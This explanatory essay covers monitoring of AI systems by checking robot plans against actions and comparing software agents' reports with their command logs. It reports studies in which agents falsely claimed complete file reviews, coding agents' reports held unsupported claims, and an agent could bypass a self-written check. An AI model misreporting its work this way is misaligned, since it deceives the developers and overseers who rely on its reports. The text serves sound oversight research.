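A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf," and outputs a robot's movements. Some of these models also write down their next step before acting. A monitor can compare that step with the robot's behavior, but the same model produces both. In the tests of NVIDIA's driving models, the stated reasoning and the car's path were only weakly correlated.

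*Do What You Say* (2025) presents a method for matching a robot's actions to its written plan. After the robot's model writes a step, it generates several possible sequences of movements. An approximate dynamics model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model judges whether that result would complete the step. The robot then carries out the best match.

This check compares words with predicted effects, not measured ones, so it will not detect if the cup slips or an intruder changes the command afterward. The approximate dynamics model can also be wrong about how objects will move.

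*Pre-VLA* (2026) uses the instruction, the camera images and the robot's joint positions to screen movements before the robot makes them. On a benchmark of object-handling tasks, it raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps. Each check took about 184 milliseconds. That may be acceptable for an arm that can wait before reaching for a cup, but a drone's fastest control loop would run about 74 times in the same period.

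Checking a robot's plan before it acts has been demonstrated, but the case for comparing its commands with their measured effects is inferred from the vehicle results, at least for the models discussed here. The inference is stronger where engineers can predict those effects. They know the mechanics of a robot arm well enough to predict where its joints should be after a command and compare that with joint sensor readings, but they have no equation for whether the robot has tidied a room properly.

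### Software agents and their reports

A software agent uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files and running tests. Many users read only its final report of what it did. The software around the agent usually keeps a separate log of every command, which can be compared with the report.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something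 from every file.

Nobody had attacked these agents or told them to lie. The problem was visible in the log because the log recorded which files the agents opened and did not rely on their reports. Checking the report alone could not have shown which files an agent had skipped.

Similar problems occur in coding agents' ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The paper's detector, which compares each claim with the log, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The language model used in the detector caught 60% when it was given the same log and simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the report.

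The detector flagged about 2.2% of the faithful claims. Reports averaged almost six checkable claims, so if these errors are independent, about one in eight entirely faithful reports would trigger a false alarm. The researchers who built the detector also labeled the test data, so a test labeled by other people would be stronger evidence.

Language models can also be poor judges of whether a log supports a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared one model's judgments with hand-checked answers in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log did not support, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A monitor that uses a language model as its judge needs this kind of test before anyone relies on its alarms.

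Even a correct log may not show whether a task succeeded. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a repaired service was running and healthy, based on a real health check of an older version of the software. In another, an agent passed 225 tests but uploaded its work to the wrong place. To catch these errors, a monitor has to examine the result, as a car's monitor has to measure braking and not only record the brake command.

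Researchers have shown that comparing reports with logs works for software agents. The need to keep the log out of the agent's control is inferred from vehicles, where an intruder who controls a computer may also control the monitor running on it.

### Why missing dynamics weaken the comparison

Computing a residual requires a prediction of what the system should do. Engineers can calculate how quickly a car should slow down, but no physical law determines how many files an agent should edit to fix a bug, and two or twenty might both be reasonable. A monitor can check a specific claim, such as that the agent ran a test, but it has no general measure of how far the agent's work has departed from normal.

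Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that the agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, a share that did not depend on whether a person later had to correct the work. A large gap between the report and the log is therefore normal, so its size would make a poor alarm. Reports did resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan, but this is a tendency across many sessions and could not identify a single bad report.

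An agent in a small enough world can have something like known dynamics. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays puzzle games by writing a program to predict what each move will do. After each move, another program compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops if they differ. This resembles a residual test, but the agent wrote the model used to check it. The agent also had direct access to the game, so it could bypass the check. Few real tasks have a complete state that fits on one screen.

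A computer can often hold a software agent's command until someone has checked it, whereas a moving car has to respond to an alarm at once. Many of the agent's mistakes can also be undone, because developers keep earlier versions of their files. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 0.3% matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. A monitor could hold those few commands for closer checking and let the rest proceed, much as a car might require stronger evidence to stop than to slow down. The researchers counted these commands but did not test a monitor that held them, so this idea is an inference from vehicles. The monitor could also miss commands that are not on the list but are just as hard to undo, such as sending an email.
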